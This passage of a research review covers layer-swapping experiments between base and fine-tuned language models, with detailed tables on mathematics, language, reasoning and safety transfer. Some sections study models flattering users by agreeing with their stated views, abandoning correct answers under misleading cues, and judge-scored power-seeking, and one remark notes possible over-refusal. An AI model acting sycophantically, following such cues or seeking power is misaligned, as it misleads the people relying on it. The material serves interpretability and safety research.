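SFT had hardly changed how the models judged plain statements of fact, and on these, hybrids of the same checkpoints stayed within 0.08 of their parents' range. Only one of the 28 hybrids was reliably outside that range. On the textbook summaries, hybrids fell outside their parents' range by as much as 0.46 in Apertus and 0.15 in OLMo 2.

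This rules out general damage, but it can't show that the overshoot is specific to judgments that SFT changed. The facts judgment is far from chance, with *d′* between 1.37 and 1.78 in the intact models, so a small disturbance of the scores rarely changes which of two statements ranks higher. The authorship scores of the two classes overlap almost completely, so the same disturbance could reorder many pairs. Laubrock notes that the right control would be a judgment near chance that SFT had not changed, but did not run one.

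Being near chance can't be the whole explanation, though. The OLMo 2 hybrid with eight base layers scored 3.76 on negated statements, which is far from chance and higher than both the base model (0.63) and the SFT model (3.20). On the chats, where every score is fairly close to chance, no hybrid scored outside the range between its base and SFT models.

The overshoot can look like an improvement. The Apertus hybrid with eight base layers at the bottom judged authorship at least as well as both the base and tuned models, which suggests a way to repair side effects of SFT. Nobody has tested whether that hybrid still follows instructions.

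### Which positions in the prompt carry the change?

A stitch replaces the residual stream at every token position, so it can show at which layers a change occurs but not at which positions. Laubrock therefore ran both checkpoints on the same prompt and, at one layer, swapped their states at only some positions. The authorship prompt starts with an instruction that names the two options, followed by the text, the question, and an answer cue. Information about the text can reach the answer only through positions after the text, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

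At layer 16, the states at the text positions made almost no difference to authorship. The Apertus base model stayed at +0.43 when it received the SFT model's states for the text, but fell to −0.42 when it received the SFT model's states for everything after the text. In reverse, the base model's states after the text raised the SFT model from −0.04 to +0.41. OLMo 2 behaved the same way. By the middle of the network, then, the difference between the checkpoints is in the states where the model processes the question and prepares its answer. This agrees with Loos and Eberle, who found trained behavior concentrated at system-prompt and template tokens. Laubrock's prompts had no chat template, so the effect doesn't require special tokens.

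The two models differ in their lower layers. In OLMo 2, the text states did not carry the authorship difference at any of the 12 layers tested. In Apertus, they carried between a fifth and two thirds of it at several layers up to layer 12, and nothing from layer 14 on. The instruction before the text also carried part of the difference in the lower layers of both models.

Negated statements show more clearly how a change can move from one position to another. These are the shares of the repair that the OLMo 2 base model gained from the SFT model's states:

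| Layer of the exchange | States of the statement | States after the statement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 36% |
| 12 | 82% | 37% |
| 14 | 67% | 52% |
| 16 | 33% | 97% |

At layer 12, most of the repair is in the statement's hidden states, and the base model's upper layers can use it. By layer 16 the repair has moved to the positions after the statement, and from layer 20 on the statement's hidden states contribute nothing. SFT thus changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement, even before the model processes the answer cue. The result was much the same when the statement came before the question, so the change doesn't arise only when the question is already in context.

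In Apertus, the states within the statement never transferred more than 23% of the repair, while the states after it already transferred 96% at layer 10. In two Gemma 3 models, as in the other two models, the states after the statement carried the whole repair from about the middle of the network. The Gemma results are less certain because the base models gave the two answer words little probability.

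These exchanges don't identify the computation that produced the change. By layer 16, the positions after a text have gathered information from it in every layer below, so replacing their states transfers all of that information. Laubrock suggests, but has not tried, exchanging the statement's states at all layers up to a given depth. This would separate what SFT changed in the statement's states from what it changed in those of the later positions.

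### Swapping attention patterns instead of layers

Some related behaviors do share components. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied how models give up a correct multiple-choice answer when the prompt contains a misleading cue, such as "I think the answer is B". They tested four types of cue, including a fake earlier answer and a wrongly labeled example. In Llama 3.1 8B, they used three of the cue types to pick eight attention heads, then set those heads' outputs to what they were without the cue. This reversed 81% to 98% of the changed answers for the fourth type.

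The team also measured how the last stage of training affects this weakness. *Susceptibility*, the rise in the probability of the wrong option when the cue appears, was higher after RL than after DPO in both Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, by about 7 percentage points on one set of cues.

To locate the difference, they swapped attention patterns between the two checkpoints. In each head, the output at position $i$ is built from

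$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

where $v_j$ is the information available from position $j$ and $A_{ij}$ is how much attention position $i$ pays to it. The swap takes $A$ from the donor, which has read the same prompt, and keeps the host's own $v$ and all its weights. Swapping six middle layers moved susceptibility by 0.72 and 0.73 of the difference in the two directions for Tülu 3, and by 0.61 and 0.62 for OLMo 2. These were layers 10 to 15 and 12 to 17, counting from 0.

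Swapping attention patterns is different from transplanting layers, because the donor computes its patterns from its own residual stream, which all its lower layers have shaped. Even if RL had changed only the weights below layer 10, the patterns in layers 10 to 15 would still differ. The swap shows that much of the difference passes through the attention of those layers, but the weights responsible could be anywhere up to layer 15.

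Gupta and colleagues had required the middle layers to move more than twice as much of the difference as any control set. The first controls didn't meet this requirement, because two random sets in Tülu 3 moved 0.63 to 0.74 of the difference. Both sets included layer 17, which contains a head with a strong effect on cue-following. The team drew twenty new random sets per model, excluding layer 17 and the other layers already implicated, and all of them moved less than 0.3. Layer 17 alone moved 0.68 and 0.64, and together with the six middle layers it moved 0.88 and 0.89. The separate effects of layer 17 and the middle layers add up to well over 1, so they probably carry much of the same difference, one after the other. The swap also worked on two types of cue that the team had held back, wherever there was a measurable difference to move.

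The paper also reports actual weight transplants, though between the base model and its SFT version. Copying the base model's query and output weights for six of the cue-following heads into Tülu 3's SFT model had little effect. The model chose the suggested wrong answer 81–82% of the time, compared with 80% before. Copying the first 12 SFT layers into the base model raised that rate from 21% to 90% on prompts in chat format, higher than the SFT model's own rate.

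But the base model could hardly answer in that format. Without a cue it was right 3% of the time, compared with 72% for the hybrid and 74% for the SFT model. The 12 transplanted layers brought over nearly all the SFT model's ability to answer a multiple-choice question in chat format, and much of the cue-following may simply have come with it. The test only scores one answer letter, so it doesn't show whether the hybrid could hold a conversation.

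## Which layers carry skill in a language, and which carry reasoning?

The lowest and highest layers of a language model seem to matter most for using a particular language, while the layers between them seem to matter more for reasoning. The evidence is stronger for language than for reasoning. In the best-known experiment, the "middle" layers that carried mathematics made up most of the network. In the widest search for layers that transfer reasoning, the best location ranged from the middle of the network to near the top.

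Most of these experiments don't put tuned layers into a base model. They start with two *experts*, models that researchers fine-tuned from the same starting model for different purposes, such as Swahili and mathematics, and combine layers from both. Let $\theta_l$ be the starting weights of layer $l$, let $\Delta_l$ be the change that an expert's training made to them, and let $O$ be the set of outer layers. The hybrid's weights are then

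$$\theta_l^{\text{hybrid}} = \theta_l + \begin{cases}\Delta_l^{\text{language}} & \text{if } l \in O\\ \Delta_l^{\text{math}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Every layer of the hybrid has had some tuning, so testing it shows less about the base model than testing an ordinary transplant does. If the hybrid beats both experts, the two sets of changes can work together at different depths. But if it beats the math expert on problems in Swahili, there are two possible explanations. The Swahili layers may have helped, or the math expert's outer layers may have done harm in Swahili, in which case the base model's layers would have worked just as well. Only hybrids that include layers from the base model can separate these explanations, and few of the studies tested them.

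### Swahili at the ends, mathematics in between

Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024), in *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, wanted a model that could do mathematics in languages with almost no mathematical training data. They made math experts by fine-tuning the Llama 3.1 8B base model on English math word problems, and language experts by fine-tuning it on general instruction data, with no mathematics, in Swahili, Telugu, Bengali or Japanese. Each run used 30,000 to 40,000 examples. They kept three versions of each expert, which gave nine possible pairs per language.

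To decide which layers to combine, they measured the share of rows in each weight matrix whose average change exceeded a small threshold. In the language experts, the attention weights had changed most in the first few and last few layers, and the MLPs had hardly changed except near the top. In the math experts, the first 16 of the 32 layers had hardly changed, and the changes grew towards the top.

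These maps were only a partial guide. In one math expert, between 37% and 84% of the rows in each matrix of the last layer passed the threshold, more than almost anywhere else. Yet the math experts kept their improvement in mathematics when the team replaced their first five and last two layers with the base model's. Selecting individual rows by how much they had changed worked badly, because the improvement survived only if at least 70% to 80% of the weights kept their updates.

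The test with base layers is an ordinary transplant, since the result is a base model with 25 tuned layers. It shows that those 25 layers are enough for the gain in mathematics and that the seven outer ones aren't needed. The team then filled the outer positions with layers from a language expert, a method they call *layer swapping*. The settings that worked took three to five layers at the bottom and up to two at the top from the language expert. At each joint they allowed up to two *buffer layers*, whose weights are an average of the two experts':

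$$\theta_l = \frac{\alpha_{\text{math}}\,\theta_l^{\text{math}} + \alpha_{\text{language}}\,\theta_l^{\text{language}}}{\alpha_{\text{math}} + \alpha_{\text{language}}}$$

Averaging also worked best for the weights outside the layers, such as the embeddings. With these settings, between 21 and 29 of the 32 layers come unmixed from the math expert, so the experiment can't locate mathematical skill in a narrow band of layers.

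The buffers gave no statistically significant benefit over using the math expert's layers. Bandarkar and colleagues suggest that the experts hadn't trained long enough to drift apart, and that longer training or higher learning rates would make buffers necessary. Their learning rates were very low, at most $2 \times 10^{-7}$. A later study, described below, swapped layers without buffers between experts trained at 250 times that rate on about 10 billion tokens each, and the hybrids still worked. Those experts had learned the same tasks in different languages, which may have kept them more compatible than a language expert and a math expert would be.

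The main test was MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems that people translated into several languages. These are average scores, in percent:

| Language | Base model | Language experts | Math experts | Averaged weights | Swap, default setting | Swap, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8 | 24.7 | 29.5 | 29.3 | 32.4 | 32.8 |
| Telugu | 12.0 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 20.9 | 22.7 | 23.0 |
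| Bengali | 29.2 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 36.8 | 37.1 | 38.7 |
| Japanese | 33.6 | 35.9 | 42.7 | 38.7 | 38.5 | 40.1 |

Bandarkar and colleagues summarize this as a 10% improvement over the individual experts and other merging methods. That holds only as an average over several comparisons. The figure is near 10% if one takes the best setting for each language and averages its relative gains over the language experts, the math experts and the averaged weights. But the team chose the best setting by its score on the same test, which gives it an advantage. Averaged over the four languages, the default swap and the math experts both score 32.7. The swap helped in Swahili and Telugu, where it beat both parent models in all nine pairs, and hurt in Japanese.

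For Swahili, models fine-tuned on both kinds of data in a single run averaged 32.1, almost the same as the default swap. The best swapped model scored 37.2 and the best jointly trained one 32.8, but the swapped model was the best of nine pairs over several settings, while the jointly trained one was the best of three selected checkpoints.

The swap slightly lowered English scores, from an average of 66.2 for the math experts to 64.7 for the default Swahili hybrids. A drop would be expected if the outer layers handle language, but it would also happen if layers from two experts fitted together less well than layers from one model. The comparison also lacks a Swahili test of a math expert with base layers at both ends. If that model scored as well as the hybrid, the Swahili layers would have contributed nothing.

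### Training two skills together or apart

One possible objection to swapping layers is that joint training does the same job better. Bandarkar and Peng (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs*, compared several alternatives in four models of seven or eight billion weights. All four were already instruction-tuned, so "starting model" here doesn't mean a base model. The languages were Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, and each dataset had up to 80,000 examples.

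Full fine-tuning gave these average MGSM scores in the three languages:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.0% |
| English mathematics only | 19.6% |
| Target language only | 20.3% |
| Both datasets mixed, all layers trained | 20.4% |
| Both datasets in alternating steps, each updating its own layers | 21.0% |
| Two experts, each trained only in the layers it supplies, then swapped | 20.4% |
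| Two experts, each trained in every layer, then swapped | 21.5% |

Bandarkar and Peng found statistically significant differences between the methods, but the effects are small. The best swap beats mixed data by 1.1 points, or fewer than three of 250 problems. The methods that divide up the layers also had an advantage, because the team tried three divisions in each setting and usually reported the best, with no similar selection for mixed data. The table is good evidence that swapping does no worse than joint training, but weaker evidence that it does better.

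They also tested the division itself, on English problems. After training all the layers on mathematics, they reset some of them to the starting model:

| Layers that kept their math training | English MGSM | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 0 |
| Only the bottom eight and top four | 78.9% | 0.3 |
| All except the bottom eight and top four | 79.8% | 0.8 |
| All except the bottom six and top two | 80.0% | 0.9 |
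| All | 80.1% | 1 |

This is the control that the swaps lack, since it combines tuned layers with layers of the starting model. It supports the idea that the middle layers alone can produce most of the gain in mathematics, and that the outer layers contribute less. The shares of the gain recovered by the two complementary sets of layers add up to a little over 1, so there is no sign that the sets depend on each other. But these shares are very rough, because the whole gain is 1.7 points, or about four problems per model.

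Training every layer and then discarding the changes to some of them worked at least as well as freezing those layers from the start. This surprised Bandarkar and Peng, since the other layers had trained alongside the discarded changes. They suggest that training more weights makes it easier to find a good solution, even if many of the changes are unnecessary. The result also implies that, after such light training, the middle layers didn't rely much on new computations in the outer ones. Zhou found much more dependence between early and late layers in released chat models, which have had far more training.

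### Safety from an English expert

The refusal transplants in an earlier section stayed within one language. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, Shin and Hwang (2026) tried to move safety training from English into Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 English safety examples to make a safety expert, and on 70,000 to 80,000 general examples to make an expert in each language.

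Instead of fixing the boundaries by hand, they let the weight changes determine which expert supplies each part. For layer $l$ and module $m$ (attention or MLP), they divide the size of an expert's change by the size of the starting weights, then convert the results into shares that add up to 1:

$$n_{l,m} = \frac{\lVert \Delta W_{l,m}\rVert}{\lVert \theta_{l,m}\rVert}, \qquad p_{l,m} = \frac{n_{l,m}}{\sum_{j,k} n_{j,k}}$$

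The hybrid takes each module from whichever expert, safety or language, has the larger share, provided the shares differ by more than 0.001. Otherwise, it uses an equal blend of both, much like a buffer layer. In a 32-layer model with 64 modules, the average share is about 0.016, so the threshold is about 6% of the average. A simpler version of the method treats each layer as one unit.

In Llama, the language experts had changed relatively more in the early and late layers, and the safety expert relatively more in the middle layers. The pattern was less clear for Bengali and Swahili. But as argued earlier, the size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect on behavior, so the test of what the layers do is how the hybrids behave.

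Here are the shares of unsafe replies to harmful prompts for Llama, as judged by the model Qwen3Guard:

| Model | Korean | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.1% | 36.6% | 14.7% | 42.8% | 32.6% |
| Language expert | 54.8% | 36.9% | 17.8% | 41.8% | 37.8% |
| English safety expert | 12.4% | 16.6% | 10.3% | 24.9% | 16.0% |
| Swap with fixed boundaries | 21.7% | 23.2% | 14.9% | 25.2% | 21.2% |
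| Swap chosen by layer | 11.8% | 24.8% | 13.6% | 24.5% | 18.7% |
| Swap chosen by module | 15.6% | 22.3% | 13.1% | 26.4% | 19.3% |

All three swaps roughly halved the language experts' average rate of unsafe replies. Choosing what to swap by module was no better than choosing by whole layer. The second judge, Gemma 3 27B, also rated the swapped models safer, but the two judges disagreed a great deal about some languages. Gemma rated 58.5% of the Swahili expert's replies unsafe, compared with Qwen3Guard's 17.8%. On 50 prompts per language, Qwen3Guard agreed with human annotators 85.5% of the time and Gemma 77%, and both agreed with them least often in Swahili.

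The results in Qwen3 8B were weaker. Qwen3Guard rated an average of 32.3% of replies unsafe for the language experts and 21.5% for the swaps chosen by layer, compared with 22.2% for the starting model. The swap therefore reversed the damage from language training but barely improved on the starting model.

A useful hybrid must also keep the language expert's skill. For Llama, these are average accuracies on three multilingual tests:

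| Model | MGSM | Belebele (reading) | MMMLU (exam questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.5% | 55.1% | 37.3% |
| Language expert | 48.8% | 56.3% | 35.3% |
| English safety expert | 48.7% | 54.2% | 34.6% |
| Swap chosen by layer | 50.2% | 56.2% | 36.0% |
| Swap chosen by module | 50.7% | 55.8% | 36.2% |

(For the starting model's reading score, Shin and Hwang print an average of 50.1%, but their scores for the four languages average 55.1%.)

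The hybrids keep the language experts' scores, but there was little skill to keep. Language training raised only the reading score, by about one point, and lowered the other two. The English safety expert, which had no training in the target languages, scored within about two points of the language experts and was safer on average than any of the swaps. These experiments show that English safety training can carry over to other languages, but they provide little evidence about which layers hold skill in a language. Shin and Hwang also didn't test harmless requests that sound dangerous, so over-refusal may account for some of the improvement in safety.

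Their test of fixed boundaries is more informative about depth. In Llama's Bengali hybrids, they took the bottom 6, 8 or 10 layers and the top 2, 4 or 6 from the language expert, and the rest from the safety expert. Averaged over the three top-layer settings, the unsafe share rose from 19% with six bottom layers to 23% with eight and 28% with ten. The number of top layers made almost no difference. So something in layers seven to ten matters for safety here. That range partly overlaps layers nine to twelve, the block that ranked first in Zong and colleagues' English refusal transplants. But each step removes layers of the safety expert and adds layers of the less safe language expert, so either change could be responsible.

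General ability showed no steady trend across the nine hybrids. The average score on the three tests stayed between 41.9% and 45.0%. If the bottom layers carried much of the new skill in Bengali, adding more of them from the language expert should have raised that average.

### Long reasoning in French, Chinese and Swahili

Models that write out long reasoning tend to do so in English, even when the question is in another language. Training them to reason in the user's language usually lowers their accuracy. Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026), in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, measured this drop under matched conditions, then tried to remove it with a layer swap.

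They started from a true base model, Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers. They took nearly 500,000 English examples from Olmo 3's training data, mostly in mathematics and code, and had a model translate them into French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Swahili. For each language they trained two experts on the same questions and answers. One, the *native* expert, reasoned in that language, and the other reasoned in English. They trained an eleventh expert entirely in English.

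The language swaps described earlier combined different skills. Here the experts have learned the same skills in different languages, which gives a cleaner way to ask which weight changes depend on the language. For each layer $L$, Lasbordes and colleagues computed the average cosine between the weight changes of the six experts that reason in their own language:

$$\bar{c}_L = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{X<Y} \frac{\langle \Delta_L^{X}, \Delta_L^{Y}\rangle}{\lVert\Delta_L^{X}\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_L^{Y}\rVert}$$

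The sum runs over the 15 pairs of languages. A value of 1 means training moved the weights in the same direction in every language, and 0 means the directions had nothing in common. The average was low at both ends of the network, rose sharply between layers 9 and 13 (counting from 0), and stayed near 0.6 from layer 13 to layer 22. The sizes of the changes were similar at all depths.

The team also reports the share of the variation that lies along a single direction, which was 65% to 74% in the same layers. This adds little independent evidence. Six changes of equal length with a cosine of 0.6 between each pair would give

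$$\frac{1 + 5 \times 0.6}{6} \approx 67\%$$

Similar changes in the middle layers of two experts suggest that those layers are interchangeable, but not that swapping them would improve anything. To test this, the team copied ten-layer blocks from the English expert into the French one at seven positions. Accuracy rose clearly only when the block included the middle layers. Nearly all of the reasoning remained in French as long as the block stayed within layers 0 to 22, but the model increasingly reasoned in English as the block extended further up. This is the clearest evidence in any of these studies that particular layers control the output language.

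The boundary isn't the same in every language. In Chinese, copying layers 13 to 22 made about 60% of the replies switch to English partway through. Stopping at layer 20 kept the reasoning in Chinese. For the other languages the team used layers 13 to 22, with these average accuracies over five tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and code:

| Language | Native expert | With English middle layers | Expert reasoning in English | Share of the gap closed |
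|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 72.4% | 74.7% | 75.0% | 89% |
| German | 72.6% | 75.2% | 75.7% | 83% |
| Spanish | 72.4% | 74.8% | 74.3% | Over 100% |
| Chinese | 70.8% | 71.6% | 73.9% | 27% |
| Swahili | 67.0% | 69.1% | 70.5% | 60% |

In all five hybrids, nearly all the reasoning stayed in the intended language. The team used the French tests to choose the transplant position and adjusted it for Chinese, so the German, Spanish and Swahili results are the fairest test of the method.

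Swahili shows most clearly which layers carry skill in a language. The English expert averaged only 38% on Swahili questions, but replacing the Swahili expert's ten middle layers with the English expert's raised the Swahili expert's score from 67% to 69%. The gap between the two experts in Swahili therefore comes mostly from the other 26 layers. Training in Swahili may well have changed the middle ten too, but the changes from English training worked at least as well.

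It is less certain that the swap transfers better reasoning. In French, the largest gain was on MGSM, the easier of the two mathematics tests, where the swap raised accuracy from 92.8% to 97.4%. The hybrid scored higher than both the French expert that reasons in English (94.5%) and the English expert on the same French problems (95.7%), so at least part of the gain may come from something simpler than better reasoning, such as fewer slips in the final answer. On AIME, a set of difficult competition problems, the swap raised accuracy from 55.7% to 59.1%, which closed about half of the gap to the expert that reasons in English (62.8%). In Swahili, it closed less than a quarter of the gap on AIME.

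The gain also depended on the donor. With layers 13 to 22 from the Chinese or German expert, the French expert averaged 72.3% and 72.1% respectively, no better than before. Lasbordes and colleagues suggest that the base model already reasons internally in a form close to English, so English training improves the middle layers more effectively. Another possible reason is that the English expert had cleaner data, since it trained on the original texts while all the others trained on machine translations. Training an English expert on text translated into another language and back would help separate the two explanations.

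Part of the remaining gap probably comes from poor comprehension of the question. When the native experts received the test questions in English but still reasoned in their own languages, accuracy rose by 1.3 to 1.4 points for the three European languages, 3.7 for Chinese and 5.5 for Swahili. Better reasoning layers would not fix a misunderstanding that arises in lower layers.

A French trial with SmolLM3 3B, a smaller model from another family, gave a similar average gain, from 53.6% to 55.0%. The gain came mainly from MGSM and general knowledge, while the AIME score rose by less than one point and the science score fell by nearly two.

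### Moving a reasoning block up and down the network

If reasoning depends on the middle layers, a block from a reasoning model should help most when it comes from the middle. Lee and colleagues tested this in six sets of models from the Ministral, Qwen and Llama families, choosing the layers with a method borrowed from brain research. Each set has a base model, an instruction-tuned host and a reasoning-trained donor.

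Their method samples a model's internal activity at 11 points in every layer while the model reads mathematics problems, and computes the similarity of every pair of points with CKA. It then treats the similarities as the probabilities of a random walk. With $W_{uv}$ a cleaned-up similarity between points $u$ and $v$, the chance of stepping from $u$ to $v$ is

$$P_{uv} = \frac{W_{uv}}{\sum_{v'} W_{uv'}}$$

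The leading informative eigenvector of $P$ gives each point a coordinate, and points with similar patterns of connection get similar coordinates. Averaging within a layer gives one number per layer, $g_\ell$. After aligning the two models' coordinates, the researchers looked for layers where training had moved this number most:

$$|\Delta_\ell| = \left|g_\ell^{\text{reasoning}} - g_\ell^{\text{base}}\right|$$

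The *region* is the longest unbroken run of layers where the smoothed value is at least 70% of its peak. For Llama the threshold was 85%, because 70% would have selected almost half of the network. They copied this region into the host, then copied blocks of the same width from other depths, shifting the position by two layers each time. With a few extra comparison blocks, this gave 85 positions across the six hosts.

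The table compares the region with a block of the same width from the exact center. The accuracies are averages over a set of 87 mathematics problems and the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025:

| Host | Region, as depth in the network | No transplant | Region | Central block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 62–96% | 39.6% | 47.9% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 7B | 43–68% | 33.4% | 38.0% | 33.4% |
| Ministral 8B | 74–94% | 48.6% | 52.2% | 45.3% |
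| Llama 8B | 47–72% | 15.6% | 17.5% | 16.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 52–67% | 33.9% | 38.3% | 31.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 40–55% | 55.2% | 57.4% | Same as region |

These results only partly confirm that the layers useful for reasoning are in the middle. No region starts below 40% of the depth, which agrees with the language-swap finding that the lowest layers matter little for reasoning. But two of the six regions are near the top, and transplanting the exact center made the host worse in three models. The useful layers are better described as the middle and upper part of the network, and the best position depends on the model.

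Position clearly matters, though. On each of the three tests, the average gain rose with the number of region layers in a block, and blocks with none lowered accuracy on average. After receiving a block from the region, hosts still solved 91.9% of the problems they had solved before, compared with 82.2% for blocks outside the region. They also solved 18.1% of the problems they had previously failed, compared with 10.0%.

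The chosen regions work well, but they change with the threshold and the reference model. Raising the threshold from 70% to 80% moves Qwen 7B's region to layers 4 to 7, and lowering it to 60% moves Ministral 8B's to layers 2 to 9. Using the instruction-tuned model instead of the base model as the reference moves all three Ministral regions into the first 14 layers. The team didn't test these exact alternatives, but blocks that mostly overlapped the three shifted Ministral regions always did worse than the original region.

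A region also carries only part of the donor's skill. On 413 problems not used to choose the layers, the transplant raised Llama 8B's score from 50.1% to 53.8%, about a tenth of the gap to its donor, which scored 86.0%. Both Qwen models recovered about a fifth of the gap. This measure means little for the Ministral family, where the donors were barely better than their hosts, or even worse.

A graft does more than copy the donor's answers, since the three Ministral hosts also improved on AIME problems that their donors failed. However, the prompt may have weakened those donors by replacing their default instruction to write out their thinking first. Longer answers don't fully explain the gains. When the team forced hosts to keep writing by adding the word "Wait" whenever they stopped early, accuracy rose in some models and fell in others, and it rarely matched that of the region transplant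 on AIME.

The same method worked outside mathematics. In a medical version of Llama 8B, it picked out layers 13 to 18. Copying these six layers into the instruction-tuned model that the medical one was built from raised accuracy on medical exam questions from 63.2% to 69.6%. The medical model scored 73.0%, so the six layers recovered about two thirds of the gap. They overlap with the layers that carried reasoning in the same architecture (15 to 22), so the middle of the network isn't used only for reasoning.

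### Reasoning layers in a real base model

Lee and colleagues chose the six hosts because they could already follow instructions and solve mathematics problems, whereas a base model might fail because it doesn't format its answers properly. They also ran one set of transplants into the OLMo 3 7B base model, with donors from eight stages of its fine-tuning for reasoning.

The untouched base model solved an average of 34.7 of the 87 problems. These are the results with seven transplanted layers, for three of the eight donors:

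| Layers copied (of 0–31) | Donor after 1,000 steps | Donor after 8,000 steps | Final donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 30.0 | 27.3 | 22.3 |
| 8–14 | 35.0 | 41.3 | 41.7 |
| 14–20 | 39.0 | 38.7 | 43.0 |
| 22–28 | 35.0 | 39.7 | 44.7 |
| 24–30 | 36.7 | 42.3 | 12.3 |

With the final donor, every tested block that started between layer 4 and layer 22 helped, by 2 to 12 percentage points, with no clear peak in the middle. Layers 8 to 14, where the internal activity had changed in the pattern the team followed, ranked fourth among the 13 positions. The order of the useful blocks could easily change, because there were only 87 problems and the base model solved between 30 and 39 of them depending on the run.

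The failures at the two ends are much larger than this noise. Layers 0 to 6 did more harm the longer the donor had trained. Layers 24 to 30 helped when they came from an early donor but ruined the model when taken from the final one. With more training, these late layers may have come to depend on states that the base layers below don't produce. Copying the last eight layers of a reasoning model into the medical model also sharply reduced accuracy and often led to repetitive text. Late layers don't always fail this way, since those of OpenMath2 strongly affected the next token even with base layers below them.

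As with the SFT blocks that Zhao and colleagues swapped, layers from the start or end of the network may do badly because they don't fit well with the model that receives them, even if they hold some of the skill. Reasoning may therefore depend on changes at many depths, with the middle layers being the easiest to transplant.

Copying layers 8 to 14 clearly transferred only a small fraction of what reasoning training had added. On AIME 2024, the OLMo base model got 9 of 120 answers right and the fully fine-tuned donor got 85. Copying the seven layers raised the base model's score by between 2 and 8 percentage points across the two AIME years, whichever stage the donor came from. The comparison with the donor isn't exact because the donor was allowed longer answers.

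## Do inserting tuned layers and restoring base layers point to the same place?

For some behaviors, restoring base layers removes the behavior at about the same depth where inserting tuned layers produces it. For others, the two depths are far apart, usually because it takes many more tuned layers to produce the behavior than base layers to remove it. A study that runs only the removal test can therefore make a behavior look concentrated in far fewer layers than it is.

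### One missing link

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains the disagreement with a small hypothetical circuit. Suppose component C becomes active only if both A and B are active (an AND gate). Switching off either A or B switches off C, so a removal test finds both. With everything off, switching on A or B alone has no effect, so a test that adds one component at a time finds neither. If either A or B is enough to activate C (an OR gate), the adding test finds both and the removal test finds neither.

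*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) points out that a search that adds components greedily may therefore discard A, because adding it changed nothing, and recover only half of an AND gate. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses the disagreement between the two tests to classify connections. Those that only the removal test detects belong to AND gates, those that only the adding test detects belong to OR gates, and those that both detect contribute independently.

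The same reasoning applies to layers. Suppose a behavior in a 32-layer model needs the tuned versions of layers 10 and 22. If we replace the tuned model's layers with base layers from the bottom up, the behavior disappears at layer 10. If we put tuned layers into the base model from the bottom up, it appears only at layer 22. Restoration identifies the lowest layer that the behavior needs, and insertion identifies the highest. If either tuned layer is enough by itself, the behavior appears at layer 10 during insertion and disappears only at layer 22 during restoration.

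The distance between the two curves also has an exact meaning. Let $R_n$ be the recovered share with tuned layers 1 to $n$ in the base model, and $L_n$ the share lost with base layers 1 to $n$ in the tuned model. As before, $L_n = 1 - R(\text{upper})$, so

$$L_n - R_n = 1 - R(\text{upper}) - R(\text{lower})$$

This counts the embeddings with the lower layers and the output head with the upper ones. The right-hand side is the interaction between the two parts, which Zhou measured in logits. The two curves coincide if the parts contribute independently, but if the behavior needs both parts, restoring base layers removes it before inserting tuned layers can produce it.

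Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove a similar result for activation patching inside a single model, where the two runs differ in their prompts instead of their weights. Removing a component's contribution from the normal run and adding it to the altered run give effects that differ by an interaction $I$, with

$$|I| \le \lVert\delta_M\rVert\,\lVert\delta_B\rVert\,\max\lVert\nabla^2\Psi\rVert$$

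Here $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses it, and the last factor measures the curvature of the rest of the network's response. The two tests ranked attention heads almost identically (rank correlation 0.996) when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, but the correlation was only 0.10 on a task about year ranges in GPT-2 XL. By analogy, insertion and restoration should agree best after light tuning, which changes the model's states only a little.

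### Easy to remove, hard to install

Zhao and colleagues swapped blocks in both directions, but their scores changed too little for a useful comparison. Sharma and Trivedi provide a better one. Their main hybrids, described earlier, restore base layers below tuned ones. They also built the reverse, with tuned layers 1 to $n$ below base layers, to test whether the tuned layers could install the behavior.

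Inserting tuned layers and restoring base layers crossed their midpoints within about three layers of each other for two behaviors: declining power when offered it in a question, and answering correctly on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With only 100 prompts per behavior, a difference of a layer or two would mean little.

The power-seeking score may partly measure a model's habit of describing itself as a limited AI assistant, rather than its attitude to power. In one printed example, the model is asked whether it can serve as a computer system with sole authority over America's banks. The tuned Qwen2.5 7B replies that it lacks the capability. The hybrid with 13 base layers at the bottom gives an overview of what such a system might look like, and the judge model counts this as seeking power.

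Sycophancy gave a very different result. In this test, a user states personal views and asks a question, and the score is how often the reply agrees with the user. Tuning makes the models agree less. Restoring base layers reversed this once the restored layers reached 19% to 25% of the depth in Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Tülu 3 8B, which is about six to eight of their 32 layers. But inserting tuned lower layers never brought the base model down to the tuned model's rate in Llama 2 or Tülu 3, and did so only at layer 23 in Mistral.

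"Never" can apply only to the depths tested, because a hybrid with all 32 layers tuned would differ from the tuned model only in its final normalization and output head, and should score about the same. For these behaviors, Sharma and Trivedi generally tested every other layer and stopped at the depth where replies broke down. Even so, the contrast with the six to eight layers needed for removal is large.

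This also casts doubt on one of their explanations. Sycophancy rose the most in Tülu 3, a model trained only with SFT, and they suggest that SFT may learn superficial patches that are easier to remove than the effects of reinforcement learning. But if inserting tuned lower layers doesn't produce the change, the change isn't confined to a few shallow layers. The chat version of Llama 2, whose training included reinforcement learning, reverted just as early.

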